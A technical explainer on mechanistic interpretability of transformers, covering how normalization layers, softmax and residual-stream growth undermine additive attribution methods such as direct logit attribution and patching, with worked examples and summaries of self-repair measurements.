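# How normalization, softmax and attention sinks complicate circuit analysis of transformers

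## What circuit analysis assumes about a transformer

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a network's weights and internal values to work out how it computes these scores. Circuit analysis is the part of this work that studies circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that carry out a specific behavior, such as repeating a name from earlier in the text.

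To find a circuit, a researcher needs to know how much each component contributed to the output. This is easy where contributions add up, as they do in much of a transformer. A few operations between the additions make it harder, especially the normalization layers and the softmax inside attention.

### The residual stream as a sum

At every token position the model keeps a vector, the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. A series of layers then acts on it. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time. Every head and every MLP computes a vector from the stream and adds it back in. Nothing overwrites what was there before, so the final stream at position $i$ is a plain sum:

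$$x_i^{\text{final}} = \text{embedding}_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} h_i + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m_i$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this sum the basis for analyzing language models. Textbooks usually describe a layer as stacking the results of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix, which hides part of the sum. The paper splits that matrix into one block per head, which gives the same result but shows that each head adds its own vector independently of the other heads in the layer.

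If everything that reads the residual stream were linear, its response to a sum would equal the sum of its responses to each term. The model's last step, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, turns the final stream into logits, so each logit would split into one number per component. A head in layer 2 reads a stream that is itself a sum, so its output would also split into one piece from the embedding and one from each component of layer 1. Repeating this through every layer would turn each logit into a sum over paths from an input token to the output.

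For a model with one layer of attention heads and no MLP, the whole expansion fits on a line. Write $t_j$ for the token at position $j$ (a list of zeros with a single one), $W_E$ for the embedding matrix, and $A^h_{ij}$ for the attention weight, the share of head $h$'s attention that goes from position $i$ to position $j$. Then

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j$$

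The first term is the direct path. It involves only the current token, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". The other terms are paths through one head each. With two layers of 12 heads there are 169 paths: the direct one, 24 through a single head, and 144 through a head in the first layer and then a head in the second. The number grows quickly with depth, but a researcher can hope to discard most of them. Elhage and colleagues ignored the two-head paths in the two-layer model they analyzed because those paths had only a small effect on the loss.

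### Where a head attends and what it moves

The matrix $W_{OV}$ in that formula is half of an attention head. The other half produces the weights $A_{ij}$.

A head first multiplies the stream at the current position by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the stream at each position up to the current one by $W_K$ to get keys. The dot product of a query and a key is the attention score for that pair of positions:

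$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

(Implementations also divide the score by a constant, the square root of the head's width.) The softmax turns the scores from one position into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Finally the head collects a weighted sum from the positions it attends to and adds the result to the stream:

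$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ governs where a head attends, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ governs what information it moves from there. A researcher can study the two separately.

Elhage and colleagues illustrate a consequence of this split with a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its query-key part links "keep" with "in" and "at", and its output-value part links "keep" with "mind" and "bay". No entry in either matrix involves all three words, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They found such errors to be common in the weights of their one-layer models.

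They justified treating the halves separately with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention weight, then run again with those weights forced into place. Because the weights are constants in the second run, the logits of an attention-only model without normalization are an exactly linear function of the tokens. This is the original case of freezing, which means treating a quantity that depends on the input as a constant during analysis. The frozen model does not explain why the weights took the values they did.

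Part of that account can be recovered, because the scores also expand into paths. A score is a product of two streams, each a sum of contributions, so it expands into one term for every pair of contributions. Elhage and colleagues used this expansion to explain induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by predicting "B" after "A B … A". A head in the first layer writes, at the position of "B", which token came just before it. The induction head in the second layer builds its keys from that information, so the second "A" gets a high score with the position of "B", and the head copies "B" to the output. This mechanism is a single identifiable term in the expanded score. The expansion stops at the scores because the softmax comes next.

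### Normalization and the other parts that are not linear

The formulas so far leave out a step. Before a head or an MLP reads the stream, a normalization layer rescales it. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the standard version, LayerNorm, to stabilize and shorten training. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac1d\sum_k x_k, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}$$

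Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, the main alternative, skips the mean and the bias:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_k x_k^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Dropping the mean subtraction seems to affect performance little. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) replaced LayerNorm in a 200-million-parameter model with a variant of RMSNorm that had a single learned gain, and the model performed the same. Even when a model does subtract the mean, the operation is linear, so researchers can fold it, along with $\gamma$ and $\beta$, into the neighboring weight matrices. They cannot fold in the division, because the denominator, called the normalization scale, depends on the whole vector, and the model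 recomputes it for every token, in use as well as in training. Batch normalization, an older method common in vision models, can be folded in completely because after training it divides by fixed estimates.

In GPT-2 and most later language models the normalization sits in front of each reader, an arrangement that goes by the name pre-norm:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}_1(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}_2(x)), \qquad \text{logits} = W_U\,\text{Norm}_f(x^{\text{final}})$$

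GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, therefore has 25 normalization layers: two in each layer and one before the unembedding. In such a model the residual stream is still an exact sum. It is the reading that fails to be linear, and it fails in several places:

- The normalization scale depends on every contribution to the stream, so adding one contribution changes how strongly the next component reads all the others.
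- The softmax makes the attention weights from one position share a fixed total, so a higher score for one token lowers the weight of every other.
- The MLP passes each neuron's input through a curved function such as GELU. Many newer models also use gating, which multiplies the result by a second linear reading of the same stream.
- Many models mark position by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on where the token stands. For a given pair of positions this is still linear, but the effective query-key matrix changes with the distance between the tokens, so there is no longer one matrix to inspect.

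In the post *Attribution Patching*, Nanda identifies two more nonlinearities. The first is the multiplication of attention weights by value vectors, both of which depend on the input. The second is the final softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. Researchers can mostly avoid the softmax by measuring the difference between two logits, such as those for a right and a wrong answer. This equals the difference in log probability and is close to linear in the final residual stream.

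### Measuring what a component contributes

Four measures recur in this literature. The first two concern only the last step of the model. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, define the direct effect of a component by taking its output $c$ out of the final residual stream $r$ and recomputing nothing except the final normalization:

$$\text{DE}(c) = W_U\,\text{Norm}_f(r) - W_U\,\text{Norm}_f(r-c)$$

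It answers how far the logits would move if this one contribution were missing at the end. Direct logit attribution is the common shortcut. It keeps the scale $\sigma(r)$ from the original run and projects the component's output straight onto the unembedding:

$$\text{DLA}(c) = W_U\left(\gamma \odot \frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(r)}\right)$$

Researchers use it to rank all heads and MLPs in a single run by how much each adds to a given logit. When the scale is constant, the two formulas give identical results, so any difference between them comes only from the scale.

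Neither measure registers a component that works through later ones. The first-layer head in the induction circuit may write nothing of direct use to the unembedding, and the circuit still depends on it. For such cases there is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting some activations during a run with stored ones from a run on a different input. (Causal tracing, resample ablation and interchange intervention are other names for it or for close variants.) *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The researcher runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied over from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that activation carried the information that mattered.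 With $m$ for the measured output, $a$ for the activation, "clean" for the prompt it comes from and "corr" (corrupted) for the prompt it goes into, the effect is

$$m(\text{corr};\; a \leftarrow a_{\text{clean}}) - m(\text{corr})$$

Activation patching does not assume linearity, because the model recomputes everything downstream of the patch, including normalization scales and attention weights. But the results depend on the direction of the patch. Nanda points out that if either of two heads could do a job alone, copying each head's clean activations into the corrupted run identifies both heads as important, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run identifies neither.

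Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation tested. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a first-order estimate, using the gradient of the output with respect to each activation:

$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{corr}}}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every activation in the model. Nanda reckons this is about 30,000 times faster than real patching for each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He recommends using it for a first search, then applying real patching to whatever turns up. In GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model has to pick the right one of two names, the estimates matched real patches well for the outputs of single heads but poorly for the first MLP and for whole residual streams.

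### From setting normalization aside to complaining about it

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues avoided most of the obstacles by studying transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They called leaving out MLPs a very dramatic simplification, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They also ignored normalization, but regarded this as a more superficial change because the adjacent weights can absorb it "up to a variable scaling".

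The models had normalization. According to an appendix, they applied it at every read from the residual stream, and only the equations omit it. Baroni and colleagues later mistakenly listed the work among those that trained models without LayerNorm. The appendix treats the scale as a varying weight on all paths through a given normalization layer, but notes that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare. It also suggests that training with batch normalization might be worth trying.

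By 2023, researchers were writing more critically about LayerNorm. While developing attribution patching at Anthropic, Nanda and colleagues expected it to work almost perfectly on the residual stream near the last layer, because little computation remains after that point. It did not, and the post describing the method concluded that "LayerNorm completely breaks things". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) repeated the warning, calling it "reason #78 for why interpretability researchers hate LayerNorm".

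Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, lists three problems that normalization causes for circuit analysis. Directions in the residual stream do not translate directly into changes in the logits. The model does not separate into paths unless researchers approximate the normalization. And nobody knew whether normalization does some important computation of its own, in which case approximating it would hide part of the mechanism. Most circuit work used the approximation anyway. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, freeze both the attention patterns and the normalization scales before they draw their graphs of a model's computation. They trace the practice of freezing attention patterns to the 2021 framework.

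## How normalization breaks additive attribution

Division by the normalization scale is the only step in LayerNorm that prevents additive attribution. Researchers fold the other steps (the mean subtraction, the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$) into the neighboring weights before the analysis, without changing the model's outputs.

### Folding normalization into the weights

Suppose a component reads the residual stream through a weight matrix $W$ and a bias $b$. With LayerNorm in front of it, the component computes

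$$W\left(\gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta\right) + b$$

The LayerNorm bias $\beta$ is the easiest to remove, because $W\beta$ is the same vector for every input and can be added to $b$. The gain is almost as easy. Multiplying coordinate $k$ by $\gamma_k$ and then applying $W$ gives the same result as multiplying column $k$ of $W$ by $\gamma_k$, so $W$ becomes $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$.

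Subtracting the mean multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix, $P = I - \frac1d \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, which removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction. The reading matrix can absorb $P$ too. Alternatively, researchers center the matrices that write to the stream. If every write has mean zero, so does their sum, and subtracting the mean has no effect.

With $W'$ and $b'$ for the new weights, the component now computes

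$$\frac{W'x}{\sigma(x)} + b'$$

For a centered vector, ignoring the small constant $\epsilon$, $\sigma(x)$ equals $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d$, so after folding, LayerNorm only rescales each vector to length $\sqrt d$. RMSNorm reduces to the same operation but has no mean or bias to fold.

If the stream is a sum of writes $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the scale that remains is given by

$$\sigma^2 = \frac1d\left(\sum_i \lVert c_i\rVert^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} c_i\cdot c_j\right)$$

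Each write affects the scale $\sigma$ through its own length and its overlap with every other write. A later component reads $W'c_i/\sigma(c_1+\dots+c_n)$ from write $i$, and the size of this term depends on every other write, even those that $W'$ maps to zero. In GPT-2 Small, a head in the first layer writes to the stream before 24 of the model's 25 normalization layers, so removing that head changes the scale at all 24. An attention score depends on two scales, one at the query position and one at the key position.

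### Two worked examples

The problem appears even with two coordinates. Suppose normalization rescales vectors to length 1, without centering, and the output is the first coordinate of the result.

Suppose two components write $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$ to the residual stream, and the output is the stream's first coordinate divided by its length. The stream is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so the output is $3/5 = 0.6$. Frozen attribution keeps the length fixed at 5 and splits the numerator between the writes, so the first gets $3/5 = 0.6$ and the second gets $0/5 = 0$. But without the second write, the stream is $(3,0)$, its length is 3, and the output is 1. The second write therefore lowers the output by 0.4, even though its attribution is zero. Some neurons in real language models work mainly by changing the length in this way, which adjusts the model's confidence.

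Now suppose there are three writes, $(3,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The stream is $(4,2)$, with length 4.472, and the output is 0.894. Frozen attribution assigns $3/4.472 = 0.671$ of that output to the first write. Without that write, the stream is $(1,2)$, with length 2.236, and the output is 0.447, so it falls by only 0.447. Halving the length doubles the second write's contribution from 0.224 to 0.447, which offsets a third of the 0.671 loss. This is self-repair, in which the rest of the model compensates for a missing component. Here the compensation comes entirely from normalization, since the other components' writes are unchanged.

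The same arithmetic gives the exact error of direct logit attribution in a full model. Let $\ell$ be a logit (without its constant bias), $a$ the frozen attribution of component $c$ to it, $\sigma$ the original final scale and $\sigma'$ the scale once $c$ is gone. Then

$$\text{DE}(c) = a - \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)(\ell - a)$$

The correction is the relative change in scale multiplied by what the rest of the stream contributes to the logit. A small change in scale can therefore matter, because the rest of the stream usually contributes far more than any one head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that a scale ratio of 1.02 shifts a gap of 10 logits between two tokens by 0.2 logits. In many models, a head's direct contribution counts as significant when it exceeds 1 logit.

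The scale usually falls when a component disappears. With $r$ for the final stream,

$$\lVert r-c\rVert^2 = \lVert r\rVert^2 - \lVert c\rVert^2 - 2\,c\cdot(r-c)$$

so the stream gets shorter unless $c$ points against the rest of it strongly enough to outweigh its own length. A shorter stream means a smaller divisor, which amplifies whatever is left. If the rest of the stream favors the token in question, the amplification hides part of the damage. If the rest is against the token, the damage gets worse.

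### The Jacobian and gradient methods

Gradient-based attribution has a different problem with the scale. The Jacobian of LayerNorm, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, is

$$J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\left(I - \frac1d\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} - \frac1d\, z z^{\top}\right), \qquad z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The middle term in the parentheses removes changes to the mean. The last term removes any change along $z$, the direction of the centered stream, because making a vector longer without turning it leaves its normalized version the same. Changes perpendicular to both the stream and the all-ones direction pass through, multiplied by $1/\sigma$ and the gain.

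A common attribution method, Gradient × Input, multiplies each part of the input by the gradient with respect to it. The sum over all parts measures the effect of a small change along the whole input vector, which LayerNorm almost entirely cancels. The Jacobian shows that only a fraction $\epsilon/(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon)$ of the total survives, and without the constant $\epsilon$ the total would be exactly zero. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali and colleagues (2022) proved that attribution through LayerNorm never keeps its total, and they called the effect they observed in practice "relevance collapse". They fixed this by treating the standard deviation as a constant in the backward pass. This makes the layer linear, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that plain Gradient × Input then implements the corrected rule.

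The worked examples show how differently the three measures behave.

| Write | Frozen scale | Actual effect of removal | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1: (3,0) | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.384 |
| Example 1: (0,4) | 0 | −0.400 | −0.384 |
| *Sum (output 0.600)* | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Example 2: (3,0) | 0.671 | 0.447 | 0.134 |
| Example 2: (1,0) | 0.224 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| Example 2: (0,2) | 0 | −0.106 | −0.179 |
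| *Sum (output 0.894)* | 0.894 | 0.404 | 0 |

Only the frozen attributions add up to the output, and they do so because they leave out each write's effect on the scale. The removal effects are correct for each write on its own, but they do not add up because each depends on which other writes are present. The gradient reflects that the sideways writes push the output down, but it badly underestimates the largest write in the second example because most of that write lies along the stream.

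Attribution patching relies on the same gradient. Nanda argues that the approximation should hold for small patches. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the output of a single head lies mostly outside the cancelled direction. But a patch's size is judged relative to the norm of the residual stream, and a patch that replaces the whole stream is never small. Nanda used this to explain why the estimates were poor for residual streams. When Baroni and colleagues repeated the comparison on a GPT-2 Small without normalization, the estimates were no more accurate, so this explanation seems incomplete at best. Their result points to the model's other nonlinearities.

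### The measured error of direct logit attribution

For direct logit attribution there is a direct measurement. Baroni and colleagues computed both the frozen attribution and the direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The output they tracked was the logit of the correct next token. They summarized the error as

$$\frac{\text{mean of } |\text{DLA} - \text{DE}|}{\text{mean of } |\text{DE}|}$$

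The error was 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. A control model, fine-tuned for the same number of steps but with its normalization left in place, had an error of 58%, with an interval from 39% to 75%. The error in the norm-free model is zero by construction.

The 49% compares two averages, so it does not mean that a typical attribution is off by half. The paper uses this form because it found no consistent proportion between the error and the size of the effect. There is none because, in the exact formula, the error grows with the rest of the logit, which has little to do with how much the head contributes. A head with a small contribution can therefore have a large relative error.

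The 49% error also depends on which output is measured. A single logit can include an offset that all tokens share. This offset doesn't affect the final softmax, but a change of scale resizes it along with the rest of the logit. The offset cancels in the difference between two logits, which many circuit studies measure, so the error in those studies could be considerably smaller.

### Self-repair through normalization

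When a researcher ablates a component (deletes its output or replaces it with something uninformative), normalization can make the component look less important than it is. Rushing and Nanda were the first to identify this as a mechanism of self-repair. They had expected later attention heads and MLPs to account for nearly all self-repair.

Their main experiments used The Pile, a large collection of text, and several families of models, among them GPT-2, LLaMA and Pythia, a set of open models trained on The Pile. For most models they ran 1 million tokens. They ablated one attention head at a time by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, a method called resample ablation, and recorded how the logit of the correct next token changed. They also computed how much the head's frozen attribution changed (their paper calls this the direct effect). Self-repair is the difference:

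$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DLA}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired the other 0.3. Most heads contribute noticeably on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged the repair over the 2% of tokens where each head's contribution was highest.

Many heads in later layers were partly repaired, though the amount varied greatly from token to token. Repair occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia models. In these models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer read the residual stream in parallel. Only the final normalization and the unembedding follow a last-layer head, so any repair there must come from the normalization scale.

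The scale moved in the expected direction. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, it fell on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% when the replacement was the head's average output, and 100% when it was zeros. This order makes sense because a replacement vector restores some of the length lost by removing the original. For another last-layer head, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been supporting it.

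To measure how much of the repair came from normalization, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the frozen attributions of all later heads and MLPs, then assigned the rest of the repair to the final scale. The changes in later heads include any repair that runs through the softmax. On many layers of most models, normalization compensated for about 30% of a head's direct contribution.

That 30% figure depends heavily on how they averaged. For each token, they divided the repair due to normalization by the head's contribution, then limited the ratio to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were too extreme to average usefully. On many tokens the repair was larger than the head's whole contribution, so they note that the figure could partly reflect repair this large on 30% of tokens, rather than a typical repair of 30%. The lower limit also raises the average, because tokens on which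 normalization made the damage worse count as 0. They recommend treating the 30% as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. In places their paper describes it as a share of all self-repair, but they calculated it relative to the head's contribution.

The part of self-repair due to normalization is a side effect of how ablation changes the length of the residual stream vector. Before finding this, the researchers had assumed that models compensate on purpose.

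### Later measurements

Work from 2026 mostly finds a smaller effect. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied indirect object identification, a standard test task for circuit analysis. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. They then zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name and split the model's response exactly into parts, one of which is the change in final normalization. They did this in six Pythia models, choosing the ablation to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution and averaging over 2,000 prompts.

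| Model | Contribution removed (logits) | Made up by normalization (logits) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.120 | 15% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | 0.045 | 6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.028 | 4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.065 | 7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.009 | 1% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.049 | 6% |

In GPT-2 XL, the same team removed ten heads and found 0.97 logits of repair. Other heads and MLPs contributing more accounted for 0.51, and heads that normally suppress the retrieved name accounted for 0.32 by suppressing it less, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. As the team removed more heads, the normalization term never exceeded 0.21 logits, and beyond about 140 heads it became slightly negative, adding to the damage.

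These shares are well below 30%, even though zeroing outputs usually disturbs the scale more than resampling does. Part of the difference probably comes from the averaging, since Gupta and colleagues used plain means with no caps. The choice of output should matter too, because repair through the scale is proportional to the quantity it rescales, and the gap between the two names was only 4 to 5 logits in these models. The two results are therefore compatible, but the later one is the better guide for a circuit study that measures logit differences.

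In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes in scale create the appearance of backup heads. Earlier research on the same task in GPT-2 Small had identified three heads that copy the right name to the output and eight backups that contribute more when those three are missing. The team scored each remaining head by how much more its ablation mattered once the three were gone. With all normalization scales held at their original values, the backups kept about 80% of their increase, while the average score of the non-backups fell below zero. The probability that a randomly chosen backup outscored a randomly chosen non-backup rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups are therefore real, but the changing scale had inflated the apparent importance of unrelated heads.

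The size of the effect also depends on the kind of intervention. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied models judging whether statements are true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry about half of the verdict. When the researchers replaced these neurons' activations with their values on the opposite statement, or pushed them up to four times as far in that direction, the contributions of other neurons changed. To test whether the final scale was responsible, they measured it in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The ratio of the old scale to the new one stayed between 0.99 and 1.08 for a plain swap, and between 0.89 and 1.16 across all strengths. For the neurons they checked, the change in scale explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, and in half of the cases it predicted a change in the wrong direction. Several neurons also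 switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it, which a change in scale cannot cause because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number.

A swap disturbs the scale less than a deletion because it puts a new vector in place of the old one. If it shifts a neuron's activation by $\Delta a$ along its output direction $\omega$, the squared length of the stream becomes

$$\lVert h\rVert^2 + 2\,\Delta a\,(h\cdot\omega) + \Delta a^2\lVert\omega\rVert^2$$

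The middle term is negative when the new signal opposes the stream, but the last term is always positive and grows with the square of the shift, so a large enough swap makes the stream longer. For deletions, Ahmad and colleagues still consider normalization a real source of apparent repair and recommend controlling for it.

### Models that also normalize each block's output

All the formulas above assume that a component adds its output to the stream unchanged. In Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, two generations of open models from Google, that is no longer so. These models normalize what each attention or MLP block reads, and then normalize the block's output before adding it to the stream, an arrangement also known as Peri-LN:

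$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Norm}_{\text{post}}\big(\text{Attention}(\text{Norm}_{\text{pre}}(x))\big)$$

The stream is still an exact sum of block outputs, so attribution to a whole block works as before. Attribution to a single head does not. If the heads of a block produce $h_1, \dots, h_m$ with sum $s$, head $k$ adds

$$\gamma_{\text{post}} \odot \frac{h_k}{\sigma(s)}$$

to the stream, and $\sigma(s)$ depends on all the heads in the block. Direct logit attribution for one head therefore needs two frozen scales, the block's and the final one:

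$$\text{DLA}(h_k) = W_U\left(\gamma_f \odot \frac{1}{\sigma(r)}\left(\gamma_{\text{post}} \odot \frac{h_k}{\sigma(s)}\right)\right)$$

The same goes for single neurons in an MLP block.

Suppose the three writes of the second worked example, $(3,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, come from heads in one such block, and their sum is again normalized to length 1. With all three heads, the block writes $(0.894, 0.447)$. Without the first head, it writes $(0.447, 0.894)$, which has the same length but a different direction. Removing that head doubles the contributions of the other two before any later component runs.

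This makes the direct effect of a head ambiguous. A researcher can subtract the head's scaled share from the stream, which leaves $(0.224, 0.447)$ from this block, or delete the head inside the block and recompute the block's normalization, which leaves $(0.447, 0.894)$. The two procedures give the same answer in a model without output normalization, but here the researcher has to say which one they used.

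The gain $\gamma_{\text{post}}$ is applied after the division by $\sigma(s)$, so folding it into the block's output weights would change the scale $\sigma(s)$. An analyst can still use $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_{\text{post}})\,W_O$ as a head's effective output matrix, but has to compute $\sigma(s)$ with the original weights.

None of the measurements above isolates this second scale. Ahmad and colleagues included Gemma-2-9B in their checks, but they tracked only the final normalization, so their 4.5% limit does not cover changes in the scale at the end of a neuron's own MLP block. Their argument from sign changes still holds, because that scale is also positive.

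## Residual stream length, its growth with depth and its use in setting confidence

Once the residual stream is centered, the normalization scale is proportional to the stream's length, which changes greatly between the first layer and the last. In 2023, interpretability researchers noticed that the average length in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. This exponential growth makes the stream almost five times as long. Other open models have similar stretches of exponential growth, though the stream in GPT-2 Small grows even faster than exponentially, and in some EleutherAI models it gets shorter in places.

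### Why the stream gets longer

The residual stream tends to get longer as layers add vectors to it. If every write has length 1 and is orthogonal to the others, the squared lengths add up, so $L$ writes give a stream of length $\sqrt L$. Writes that point partly along the stream lengthen it faster. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, estimate that early in training the length can grow almost in proportion to the number of layers. The stream would shrink only if writes kept pointing against it, which rarely happens by chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

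For the residual stream to grow exponentially, each layer has to write a vector in proportion to the stream's length. To make the stream 4.5% longer, a layer must add a vector about 30% as long as the stream if the two are at right angles, or 4.5% as long if they point the same way. But normalization removes the stream's length from the layer's input, so the layer can't adjust its output to match. Instead, later layers have to learn weights that write larger vectors. GPT-2 XL seems to have learned such weights. When researchers fed random vectors of equal length into its MLPs, the outputs grew from layer 30 to layer 43 at about the same rate as they do on real text.

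*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) identifies the normalization gains $\gamma$ as the likely source of the growth. Many training setups exempt these gains from weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training that should otherwise discourage such large outputs. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that the gains of standard language models change in both size and direction with depth, and that about 99% of the coordinates follow a single shared trajectory.

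Training may favor growth because old information is hard to delete. To cancel an earlier write, a component would have to add its exact opposite at the right length, but normalization removes information about length from the component's input. It is easier to write new information at a larger scale so that it outweighs the old.

### The same write at two depths

When a component adds a write $c$ at right angles to the stream $r$, the stream turns through an angle $\theta$ with

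$$\tan\theta = \frac{\lVert c\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

The next normalization removes any change in the residual stream's length, so only the change in its direction can affect the next component. Suppose the stream has length 100 at layer 5 and grows by 4.5% per layer until layer 41.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stream | 100 | 488 |
| Turn caused by a write of length 10 | 5.7° | 1.2° |
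| Share of the normalized vector | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Length needed for a turn of 5.7° | 10 | 48.8 |

Earlier writes shrink relative to the stream in the same way. If a head in layer 5 writes a vector of length 10, that vector makes up a tenth of what the next component reads but only a fiftieth of what layer 41 reads, even if no later component changes it. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) uses the common name for this, the PreNorm dilution problem, which forces deeper layers to produce ever larger outputs to keep their influence.

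### Measurements on newer models

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether later layers' writes keep pace with the growing residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten math word problems. They divided the length of what each layer adds by the length of the stream it adds to. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. The direction of the writes changed at the same point. Through much of the first half, layers wrote partly against the stream, which erases information, while later layers wrote partly along it.

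A layer with a small ratio can still be important. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed what later layers wrote much less than skipping one in the first half, but the model's predictions depended just as much on the late layers as on the early ones. They concluded that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token, in steps that depend little on one another.

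*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) scores how different a model's residual stream is from layer to layer. The score is 1 if the stream is the same at every layer and equals the number of layers if the streams are all unrelated. Among sixteen models, including the Qwen3.5 family, those with 7 billion or more parameters scored between 1.15 and 2.30 despite having 32 to 64 layers. Such low scores don't by themselves show that depth is wasted, because the stream accumulates the layers' updates. Even if each of $L$ layers added something entirely new, the score would be $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2. Fifteen of the sixteen models fell 20% to 44% below that value, mainly because the updates of different layers are correlated.

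Gemma-3-12b was the exception because of its first token. In many models, the first token has an extremely long vector (a massive activation), which can dominate an average over positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector reached 310 times the normal length. When Gahtan and colleagues rescaled all tokens to the same length before averaging, Gemma-3-12b also fell below the reference value. Apart from such outliers, vector length seems to vary much more between layers than within a layer. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports tightly concentrated lengths in seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

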